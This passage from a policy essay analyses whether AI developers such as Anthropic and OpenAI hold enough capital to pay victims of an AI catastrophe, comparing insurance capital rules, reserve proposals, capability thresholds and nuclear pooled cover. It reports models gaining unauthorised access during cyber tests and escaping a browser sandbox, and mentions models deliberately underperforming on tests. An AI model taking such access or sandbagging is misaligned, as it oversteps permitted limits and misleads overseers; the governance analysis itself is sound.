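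Accounting equity, or all assets minus all recorded debts, is closer to an insurance regulator's starting point. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, a somewhat higher figure than Tully's. If Anthropic's other assets roughly equal its debts, its equity was also about $131 billion, and the share sale raised it to about $210 billion. The true figure could differ by tens of billions.

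Accounting rules for the convertible notes can easily change this number. The notes caused charges of about $34 billion in 2025 and close to $80 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly $110 billion in total. While the notes count as debt, equity is lower by at least that amount, so the estimate would be $100 billion or less. Once they become shares, the debt disappears and equity rises again. Mowshowitz considers them already converted in practice.

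The conversion helps victims, because shareholders get paid only after creditors, but by much less than $110 billion. In a bankruptcy, a noteholder could normally claim the money it lent, not the value of the shares it might have bought. A capital rule for AI developers would need to specify how to count such notes, which insurers rarely issue but AI companies have used to raise a lot of money.

Market value gives by far the largest figure, $1.5 trillion, but this is what the shares are worth to their owners. Anthropic can turn it into cash only by selling new shares. In November, when investors were eager to buy, it raised $79.4 billion by selling about 5% of the company.

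### What the money would be worth after a catastrophe

Anthropic's market value is highest when the company doesn't need to raise money for accident victims. If its share price fell by 90% after an accident, its market value would be $150 billion, and selling another 956 million shares would raise about $7.9 billion. Buyers would also expect much of their money to go to victims, so they might not buy at any price the company could accept.

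It still matters for deterrence, because the owners in this example would lose $1.35 trillion, far more than any court could collect from the company. In Shavell's model, a developer ignores any liability above its assets. Anthropic's shareholders have a much stronger reason to avoid an accident than if only the company's $200 billion were at stake, as long as investors can tell a careful company from a careless one and managers respond to investors. But the owners can't lose more from a $16 trillion disaster than from a $1.5 trillion one.

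Cash keeps its value in a crisis, but a company may spend it before victims get a judgment. If Anthropic lost all its revenue and kept paying for computing power, it would use up $200 billion in a little over two years, even with no other costs. Lawsuits over a complicated disaster could easily take longer. Losing all revenue is an extreme assumption, but Almazora notes that many of the largest customers have no long-term contracts and could leave quickly.

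The company could stop paying its suppliers, but *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's warning that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements, bring forward debt repayments and threaten its access to computing power. Without computing power, it couldn't serve its remaining customers.

In a US bankruptcy, a company can generally reject a long contract, but the supplier can then claim compensation for its losses. Suppliers and accident victims usually have the same rank, so they share whatever remains after secured lenders have taken their collateral. Suppose victims are owed $125 billion and suppliers can claim $220 billion, about half of the $441 billion that Anthropic can't cancel. If the company has $200 billion in cash to divide among these claims of $345 billion, each creditor gets 58 cents on the dollar. The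 victims collect about $72 billion, although the company had enough cash to pay them in full.

The size of the suppliers' claims would depend on whether they could find other customers for the capacity. Today they probably could, because computing power is scarce. After an AI catastrophe, governments might restrict training, and demand could collapse just as the claims arrived. If the suppliers could claim the full $441 billion, the victims would collect only $44 billion.

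A legislature could rank victims ahead of suppliers, or require developers to keep part of their cash in a trust that suppliers can't reach. Suppliers would then have a reason to watch the developer's risks, though they would probably also charge more. An asset freeze like the one in European insurance law would preserve the money for a while but wouldn't change who gets it.

### Insurance and promises to customers

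Insurance could add to the money available for victims, but Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. A cautious regulator would therefore count only the stated limit of a policy that clearly covers AI accidents.

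Anthropic has also given some indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) with no upper limit. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports these and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully pay. An uncapped indemnity is hard to fit into a capital formula because the contract contains no amount to which a regulator could apply a percentage. Caps would make the risk easier to measure but would leave customers with more of the losses.

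Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Those people would include accident victims, but the duty does not require the company to set aside money for them.

### The ratios

The denominator here is the cost of a specified accident. Four amounts cover a wide range:

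- $1 billion, the threshold for property damage in the Future of Life Institute's model bill
- $20 billion, roughly the loss that Trout (2025), who writes on insuring AI catastrophes, treats as feasible to insure
- $125 billion, the estimated cost of Hurricane Katrina
- $16 trillion, the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

If the cost of the accident is the authorized control level, the ratios are:

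| Measure of capital | Amount ($ billions) | $1 billion accident | $20 billion accident | $125 billion accident | $16 trillion accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value at the offer price | 1,500 | 150,000% | 7,500% | 1,200% | 9% |
| Market value after a 90% fall | 150 | 15,000% | 750% | 120% | 1% |
| Estimated accounting equity | 210 | 21,000% | 1,050% | 168% | 1% |
| Liquid assets | 200 | 20,000% | 1,000% | 160% | 1% |
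| Liquid assets minus a year of compute payments | 130 | 13,000% | 650% | 104% | 1% |
| Liquid assets minus $220 billion of supplier claims | −20 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |

For the $125 billion accident, Anthropic could fall anywhere on the US scale, depending on the numerator. It is above all four levels if measured by market value, but would have to submit a plan if measured by liquid assets or accounting equity. If a year of compute payments is deducted, the regulator would have to examine the company and order corrections. If the convertible notes still counted as debts, equity of $100 billion would give a ratio of 80%, and the regulator could take control. The regulator would have to take control if supplier claims count.

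The choice of numerator matters much less for the other accidents. With the $1 billion and $20 billion accidents, Anthropic is far above 200% on every measure except the last, and with the $16 trillion accident, its ratio is low enough on every measure to require a compulsory takeover. The copyright settlement alone was larger than the $1 billion threshold, and the company paid it without coming close to failure. Liquid assets would also be above every action level in the Pareto example from the section on banks, where required capital is $8 billion to $75 billion.

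The last row is harsh on Anthropic because it counts what suppliers could claim if the company closed, but not what the computing power could earn if it stayed open. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned about $2 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power, so the contracts are worth having while business is good. The US insurance formula has the same difficulty with long-term contracts in principle, but an insurer's main long-term promises are to the policyholders the rule protects, while Anthropic's are mostly to companies that would compete with victims for its assets.

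Even with the numerator and the accident chosen, lawmakers would still have to decide which action level the accident's cost represents. If they treated that cost, $125 billion, like the total of the US insurance formula, the authorized control level would be half of it, or $62.5 billion. Anthropic's ratio based on liquid assets would then double from 160% to 320%, which would put the company above every action level even though its assets had not changed.

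Liquid assets minus payments due within a year seems the best numerator for a ratio that measures whether a company could pay victims. An accountant can check both figures, the result doesn't depend on the stock market, and it doesn't assume that the company has already failed. But it still counts money that suppliers could claim in a bankruptcy, so it works only if the law also protects part of the cash for victims.

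### A ratio that rose along with the risk

Anthropic's ratio of liquid assets to a fixed accident cost of $20 billion was about 101% at the end of 2025, 610% by the October filing, and about 1,000% after the share sale. Under insurance rules, the company would have gone in less than a year from just above the level at which a regulator may take it over to a level at which the regulator would take no action.

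The danger from its models did not fall during that time. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Rijo reports that Anthropic also warned in the November 2 amendment that its models might soon reach its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

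A regulator watching only the ratio would have missed these developments, because the investors' money raised the numerator while the denominator stayed at $20 billion. To keep the ratio at 101%, the regulator would have had to raise the cost of the specified accident to almost $200 billion by November. There may be no good argument for that exact number, but a rule that never updates the specified accident would reward a developer for raising money to build riskier models.

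New capital helps victims by making a developer better able to pay for, say, a $20 billion accident. But much of Anthropic's new capital is meant for computing power, and the company will probably spend it. The filing that shows $122 billion of cash also shows the contracts that will use it up. A regulator could require a developer to get permission before its spending takes it below a certain capital ratio, as in the Swiss rule for insurers.

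### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI loses money much faster. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion. An adjusted loss leaves out some costs, so it is only a rough guide to how much capital the company used.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion of capital, loses $10.9 billion every quarter and must cover a $20 billion accident. Its ratio starts at 250%. After one quarter it is 196%, which would require a plan, and after two it is 141%, which would lead to orders from the regulator. After three quarters the ratio is 87%, and after a year it is 32%. With annual reports, the regulator would not see the decline until the company had fallen from above every action level to below all of them. AI developers would need to report at least quarterly, as US banks do.

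A capital ratio would work as intended here because the losses appear in the accounts before any accident, so the company could raise money, as Anthropic did, or train fewer models. A developer that depends on investors for its next year of spending is also especially vulnerable to an accident, because it would need new money when investors were least willing to provide it.

OpenAI's insurance would add very little. People quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* said the company has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another person said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is only 1.5% of a $20 billion loss. In the same article, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers fear that one mistake by an AI provider could lead to many connected claims at once. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered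 insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money.

This kind of self-insurance resembles the coal companies' self-bonds unless neither the company nor its other creditors can reach the money. The coal rule limits self-bonds to 25% of tangible net worth. If all of Anthropic's estimated $210 billion in equity counted as tangible net worth, it could self-bond about $52 billion, enough to cover the $20 billion accident but less than half of the $125 billion one. The rule also limits liabilities to 2.5 times net worth. Anthropic would meet that limit with a ratio of 2.1 if only the $441 billion it can't cancel counted as liabilities, but would exceed it with a ratio of 4.3 if all $900.9 billion did.

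### Which developers could pay

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Anthropic could now pay for a $20 billion accident from its cash. It could pay for a $125 billion accident only if victims collected before its suppliers did or the business survived. A start-up with $500 million could not pay for a $1 billion accident, but if it released a capable model's weights, the harm could be as large as that from a richer company's model.

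A developer inside a large, profitable company is in a stronger position. Google develops its Gemini models alongside its search and advertising businesses, which don't depend on investors' enthusiasm for the next model. If such a company had $400 billion of capital and earned $100 billion a year from other businesses, it could pay a $125 billion judgment from its capital and replace the money in about fifteen months. Its ratio for that accident would be 320%, and it could probably still borrow.

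Victims benefit from this only if they can collect from the parent. A company's owner is normally not liable for its debts, even if the owner is another company. If the parent put its models into a subsidiary with $10 billion of capital, the subsidiary's ratio would be 8%, and victims might be unable to collect from the rest of the group. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a parent liable if it runs the laboratory day to day. A regulator could instead require a guarantee from the parent before the subsidiary trains a model, so that victims would not need a long court case over who ran the laboratory.

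Large technology companies also support the independent developers, but mostly as investors and suppliers. Almazora notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all Anthropic's investors, cloud providers, customers, distributors and competitors. By November, Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business had grown to $121.3 billion. If Anthropic failed after an accident, Google would lose the value of its Anthropic shares but could still claim against the company as a supplier, alongside the victims. As a passive investor, Google would not be liable to the victims under the Institute's bill.

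## Proposals to tie AI developers' obligations to reserves or risk buffers

No law requires any of these companies to hold money for accident victims, and few people seem to have proposed one. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chatwell suggests that developers hold reserves in proportion to their revenue. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts bank capital rules to AI but doesn't require developers to hold any money. Mehta knew of no earlier design of that kind.

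More has been written about insurance and similar cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) discusses compulsory insurance for a few frontier developers, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds priced using a safety index. Developers' safety frameworks also resemble action levels, because they tie precautions to what a model can do.

A trigger of this kind is useful if somebody can measure the quantity behind it, the company can't easily manipulate the measurement, and the required response makes an accident less likely.

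### A share of revenue

Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now works on explainable AI, thinks AI companies resemble trading desks before the 2008 crisis. Their safety researchers are supposed to restrain them but receive company pay and shares. The post would make developers hold a percentage of their revenue from tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It offers these rates as an illustration:

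| Tier | Kind of model | Outputs with formal proofs | Reserve, % of token revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialised, limited to one domain | More than 80% | 1–3% |
| 2 | General frontier model that has passed standard evaluations and outside testing | Some | 5–10% |
| 3 | Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning that nobody can verify | Few or none | 20–35% or more |

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. If all of it counted as token revenue from Tier 3 models, rates of 20% to 35% would give a reserve of $10 billion to $17.5 billion. That would cover 50% to 88% of a $20 billion accident, 8% to 14% of a $125 billion one, and about 0.1% of a $16 trillion one. If OpenAI had to add that much every year and its revenue stayed the same, it would take 7 to 12.5 years to save $125 billion.

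The reserve would cost OpenAI much less than its size suggests, because the company would still own the money. Suppose investors expect a 15% return and the reserve earns 4% in government bonds. Holding the reserve would then cost 11% of its value a year, or $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion, which is 2% to 4% of revenue. Moving from a 35% rate to a 10% rate would free $12.5 billion and save about $1.4 billion a year. That saving would give OpenAI as good a reason to look for an easier way into Tier 2 as to invest in safety.

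Accountants can measure revenue, but someone also has to assign the tier. Formal proofs would help only a little, since no mathematical statement defines what makes medical advice safe. A program proven to do what its author intended can still be harmful, for example if it is a cyberweapon. Chatwell accepts that formal verification is not the same as alignment and would combine it with other tests, preferably run by independent researchers.

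Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that an unreleased model called Astra was able to attack well-protected systems on its own (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Chatwell's scheme requires no reserve for a model that no customer has paid for, or for one whose developer gives away the weights. If an accident halved OpenAI's revenue, its required reserve would fall from $17.5 billion to $8.75 billion just as victims filed their claims. Banks' income-based rules for operational risk had the same flaw.

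Chatwell incorrectly describes banks as placing capital at the central bank in case something goes wrong. Capital isn't cash set aside, and a bank can invest it in loans. An AI developer could likewise hold $17.5 billion of capital as chips, whereas cash in a protected account would still be there to compensate victims after an accident.

### Capital, insurance or fines

Chatwell prefers capital to insurance because a company holds capital before an accident, whereas insurance and lawsuits mainly compensate people afterwards. Insurance premiums would also have to change as models became more or less dangerous, which Chatwell thinks would require a derivatives market where insurers could buy protection against misaligned AI. Chatwell asks who would sell that protection.

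The difference claimed in the first argument is overstated, since a company also buys insurance before an accident. Insurers can also change their prices at each renewal without a derivatives market. But the shortage of sellers is a serious problem, as Anthropic's warning to investors about the insurance industry's capacity suggests. A reserve avoids this problem but ties up a dollar for every dollar of cover, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many unrelated risks.

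A commenter, Mordechai, doubted that AI developers resemble banks at all. Mordechai argued that banks pose direct financial risks, while people who worry about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction or the loss of livelihoods, and that AI companies don't lend money to the rest of the economy. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but replied that policymakers can control money and that it is "probably the only stick they have to hand".

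Mordechai is right about extinction, since no one would survive to be compensated. For smaller disasters, the case for a reserve doesn't depend on AI developers resembling banks. Coal companies don't lend to the public either, yet they must guarantee their clean-up costs because somebody else would otherwise have to pay. Chatwell is wrong that money is the only means of enforcement, because a legislature could also let regulators block a model.

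In the same exchange, Chatwell rejected fines, arguing that companies would be unlikely to set money aside for them because doing so lowers the return on shareholders' equity. Anthropic has proposed fines that are tied to global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Such fines could deter a rich company from breaking the rules, but a company already bankrupted by a disaster couldn't pay them.

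Chatwell expects investors to do much of the enforcement. As models become more capable, the reserve would reduce expected profits, and the shares of companies with opaque models would fall. Chatwell predicts that the reserve for such a model would grow faster than its revenue. However, a reserve set at a fixed percentage of revenue grows at the same rate as revenue, so it would grow faster only if the regulator raised the percentage. Chatwell also doesn't say what happens to a developer that falls short of the required reserve. If it could raise the money and keep running the same model, the reserve would help victims without reducing the danger.

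### Testing and isolation instead of money

Mehta's proposal covers models that developers use internally, which a revenue-based reserve misses. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to groups of experts. Three scores would determine how tightly a developer must control each model. Mehta illustrates the scores with an invented Model X, an AI research agent with about 400 users inside one company. All the thresholds are also illustrative.

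Effective compute at risk (ECAR) estimates how much harm the model could do if it were misaligned:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. *A* is the model's autonomy compared with the most autonomous system in the industry, and *R* is its reach compared with the most widely deployed one. Both *A* and *R* range from 0 to 1. Model X has a *C* of 3 × 10²⁶, an *A* of 0.70 and an *R* of 0.15, which gives 3.15 × 10²⁵.

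Model X is in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵, although it seems at first to be below that threshold. Its developer disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the estimates are uncertain, and the rule uses the upper end of each range. With an *A* of 0.85 and an *R* of 0.25, the score is 6.4 × 10²⁵. If further disclosure reduced these upper values to 0.75 and 0.20, the score would be 4.5 × 10²⁵ and the model would leave that tier. Withholding information can therefore put a model in a stricter tier, just as missing a filing deadline can drop an insurer to a lower action level.

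Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH) count the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. The formula multiplies each group's hours by a weight for its independence and another for its access to the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
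| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X needs another 412.

The alignment robustness score (ARS) measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently a model behaves safely in a standard set of tests, including hostile prompts and long autonomous tasks. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. It reliably refuses harmful requests in fixed prompts but becomes less reliable during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

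Because of these results, the developer must limit the model's network connections to an approved list and stop the model from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit. The developer also can't give the model more users or tools, and must arrange an independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the model's tier.

Mehta borrows the language of bank regulation to propose that riskier models must "post" larger buffers. But these buffers consist of testing, time, spending on safety and technical restrictions, so a developer could meet every requirement and still have no money to compensate accident victims.

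The restrictions reduce the danger directly. A developer could cut off Model X's access to the software pipeline within a day, while a coal company that failed its solvency test had to find hundreds of millions of dollars in 90 days. Mistakes also do less harm than under a capital rule. If the scores are wrong, the developer loses some research time, whereas if a capital ratio is wrong, its owners could lose the company.

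### How a developer could improve its scores

A developer could easily increase its testing hours. Hours worked by its own team count for 0.3 each, so about 1,373 more in-house hours would close Model X's gap. At $300 an hour, that would cost roughly $412,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. An independent institute with full access would need only 412 hours, but the developer may not want to grant that access. Mehta suggests discounting hours spent on attacks that others have already tried, which would make it harder to close the gap cheaply with in-house testing.

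Independence is hard to measure too. One tester told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A weight of 1.0 seems generous for testers in that position.

A developer can train a model to do well on standard tests, and a model may learn the answers by accident. OpenAI had to build a new version of one cybersecurity benchmark because it was concerned that Astra's perfect score reflected contamination, meaning the model may have seen the answers in training. A model can also deliberately underperform on a test. An insurer can underestimate its claims, but being examined doesn't change the claims themselves.

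A model's ECAR can fall even if its developer does nothing. If a competitor builds a system twice as autonomous as today's leader, Model X's upper value for *A* drops from 0.85 to 0.425, and its ECAR drops from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X then leaves the strictest tier, although it is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers this adjustment appropriate for a system that monitors the whole industry, and would tighten requirements for all developers when capabilities advance quickly. Tighter requirements might offset the drop, but a fixed scale would prevent it.

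Mehta takes several remedies for gaming from the Basel rules, which stop banks from using internal models to reduce their risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. For AI, Mehta would have regulators publish standard tables for autonomy and reach, require companies to disclose both their own scores and the standard ones, and penalise serious misreporting.

If a regulator copied the 72.5% floor instead, a developer could report an ECAR of 4.6 × 10²⁵ for Model X and avoid the strictest tier. Standard tables are safer, though officials would still need enough access to check what the model can do.

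Mehta also raises the objection that these scores could look rigorous and give false assurance, since AI capability has no accounting identity and can't be audited like a balance sheet. To address this, Mehta proposes testing the scores in a pilot first. The pilot would be voluntary because neither of the two US agencies Mehta suggests has the power to require such reports.

### Capability levels that developers judge themselves

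Several frontier developers already use triggers based on what their models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, which must halt until OpenAI has specified the safeguards.

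For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Experts can test for these abilities more easily than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Astra broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control. But someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be.

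On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its model Astra was at the Critical level. It paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's autonomous activity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical level but judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

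The trigger had two advantages over a capital ratio: OpenAI acted on a suspicion before it had finished testing, and it restricted the model before releasing it. The extra safeguards seem to have helped. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Astra never tried to break into off-limits systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases.

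It is harder to say how much the level itself slowed development. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 version of the framework had said OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical, but OpenAI was still rewriting it on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

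OpenAI controls every step of this process. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The group may ask outsiders for an opinion but doesn't have to. Management makes the final decision, and a board committee provides oversight.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, part of its safety staff, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

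The standard for safeguards also gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, whereas a rival's undercapitalisation doesn't let an insurer lower its own required capital. OpenAI must first conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and remain more protective than the competitor.

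The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but its safeguards don't include money for victims. Even at Chatwell's rate of 35%, OpenAI's reserve would cover only 9% of a $200 billion loss.

A law could keep the action levels but give the decision to someone else. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal legislation for describing the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurements or the institutions that would assess them.

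### One score for every developer

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a common measure (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and a lower score means better predictions. Developers would agree on perplexity limits and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

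Perplexity has an advantage over the amount of computing power, the measure ECAR starts from. A researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that much of the progress in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power alone would miss that progress, while perplexity would reflect better predictions.

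Anthropic's cofounder Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that developers' scores aren't comparable, because each company measures them on its own private code. He also warned that a limit on the first stage of training would push developers to do more in later stages, which might be more dangerous.

A limit based on perplexity would treat GPT-4o and o1 alike. These two older OpenAI models have almost the same score on the measure behind perplexity, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Without them, a regulator couldn't recalculate OpenAI's score, whereas an insurance commissioner can recalculate a capital ratio from the insurer's accounts.

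## Nuclear operators and the plans for pooled cover of AI catastrophes

US nuclear operators must be able to help pay for a very large accident, but nobody calculates a capital ratio to check that they can. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys a fixed amount of insurance and promises to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the insurance covers. Most plans for insuring AI catastrophes borrow from this law.

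### Who pays for a reactor accident

Congress passed the act because private insurers would not cover nuclear power at a price utilities could afford, and has since extended it to 2065, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The operator of a large plant must carry $500 million of liability insurance for the site. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of all large reactors owe a retrospective premium, which is due only after a loss. Since an inflation adjustment in 2023, they can owe at most about $158 million per reactor for one accident, plus a possible 5% surcharge, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the premiums could total roughly $15 billion, up from around $13 billion before the adjustment.

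Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million and the operators share the other $9.5 billion, which is $100 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors owes $2 billion, even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. Operators pay $25 million a year per reactor, so victims would wait four years for the last of the money unless somebody lent it.

If an accident causes $50 billion in damage, the insurance and the premiums cover $15.5 billion, or 31%. The act caps total liability at that amount. It commits Congress to review the accident and do what it finds necessary to compensate the victims in full, but it sets aside no money for this.

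The cap makes a capital ratio unnecessary. Each operator owes at most a known sum per reactor, however bad the accident, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk of extreme losses. Federal rules have instead required an ordinary test of creditworthiness, in which operators show each year that they could pay one instalment, for example with a letter of credit or from their cash flow.

### How operators came to police one another

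In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of insurance then available for the site. No accident has been costly enough to trigger the retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how readily operators would pay them.

Within months of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of engineers, some on loan from other plants, to inspect and grade each plant. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. The institute blamed the owner's management, and the company's two top executives left the following year.

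Nuclear operators probably watched each other mainly because another meltdown could have turned the public against nuclear power and led to new restrictions on every plant. Those restrictions would have cost an operator far more than its share of the bill for an accident elsewhere, which in 1979 was at most $5 million per reactor. A shared bill may therefore do less to make AI developers watch each other than its supporters expect.

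American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that provides the $500 million policies, also monitors the operators. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it rates as riskier, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*. The article also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. So insurers can sometimes price a disaster they have rarely seen. But these insurers have kept their own stake small, and their maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

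### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators pay nothing for damage above it. In the example, $34.5 billion of the $50 billion is above the cap. If such an accident has a 1-in-100,000 chance per reactor each year, insuring that part at a fair price would cost the operator $345,000 a year for each reactor. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it would cost $34.5 million. Published estimates also vary widely. The economists Dubin and Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office suggested about $600,000 in 2008.

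*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) criticises the fees that the government charged for its share of the cover. They depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator couldn't reduce them by running the plant more safely. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system has earned the government a modest amount of money. This is weak evidence that the fees were high enough, since anyone who insures against rare disasters makes a profit until one happens.

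### Compulsory cover for AI developers

Many of the plans for AI come from people connected to one company. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells AI insurance with limits of up to $50 million per customer, and would probably gain from laws that enlarge the market. Rune Kvist is its cofounder and chief executive, according to Upstarts Media. Rajiv Dattani also works there, and Cristian Trout is a research fellow. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout discloses the fellowship and says that AIUC did not fund the underlying research, which was complete before the fellowship began. The CSIS paper also has an interested sponsor, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems.

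In the 2024 paper, Trout proposes that the government cover AI disasters that no insurer could. Developers would have to join the programme and pay a fee for every training run above a certain size. If a run had a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million.

Experts, including the developers, would estimate these chances in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 10% of their peers to answer "one in 1,000" and 30% do, that answer earns a bonus. Developers would still be tempted to give low estimates to reduce their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. But the bonus doesn't depend on whether an estimate is correct, so it wouldn't penalize a mistake that most experts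 share.

The government would collect the fees, which would work as a tax on risk. Trout recommends spending them on public programmes such as safety research rather than saving them for a disaster, so compensation would have to come from taxpayers. The paper sets no limit on the cover, so victims would be better protected than under any private scheme.

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, published a year later, relies on private insurance instead. A few frontier developers would each have to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes that insurers usually exclude, such as biological attacks and critical infrastructure failures. The insurer would hold the money, and victims could claim anything beyond the policy limit only from the developer's own assets.

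Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. The government should therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would charge more.

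AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory insurance by comparison with cars. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates cars for safety and have a stake in its accuracy that an auditor hired by an AI developer lacks.

The liability rule affects how much safety an insurer would demand. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by its industry's usual practice. An insurer that covers the whole industry could then keep claims low by making every developer meet that standard, and would have little reason to raise it. Trout argues that strict liability would remove this problem, because the insurer would have to pay even if the developer had followed the usual practice.

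### A mutual and the layers above it

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue for a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and fund shared research. Because the developers' own money would be at stake, the mutual would have a reason to find out what caused an accident. By contrast, they note that most lawsuits settle without an expert investigation.

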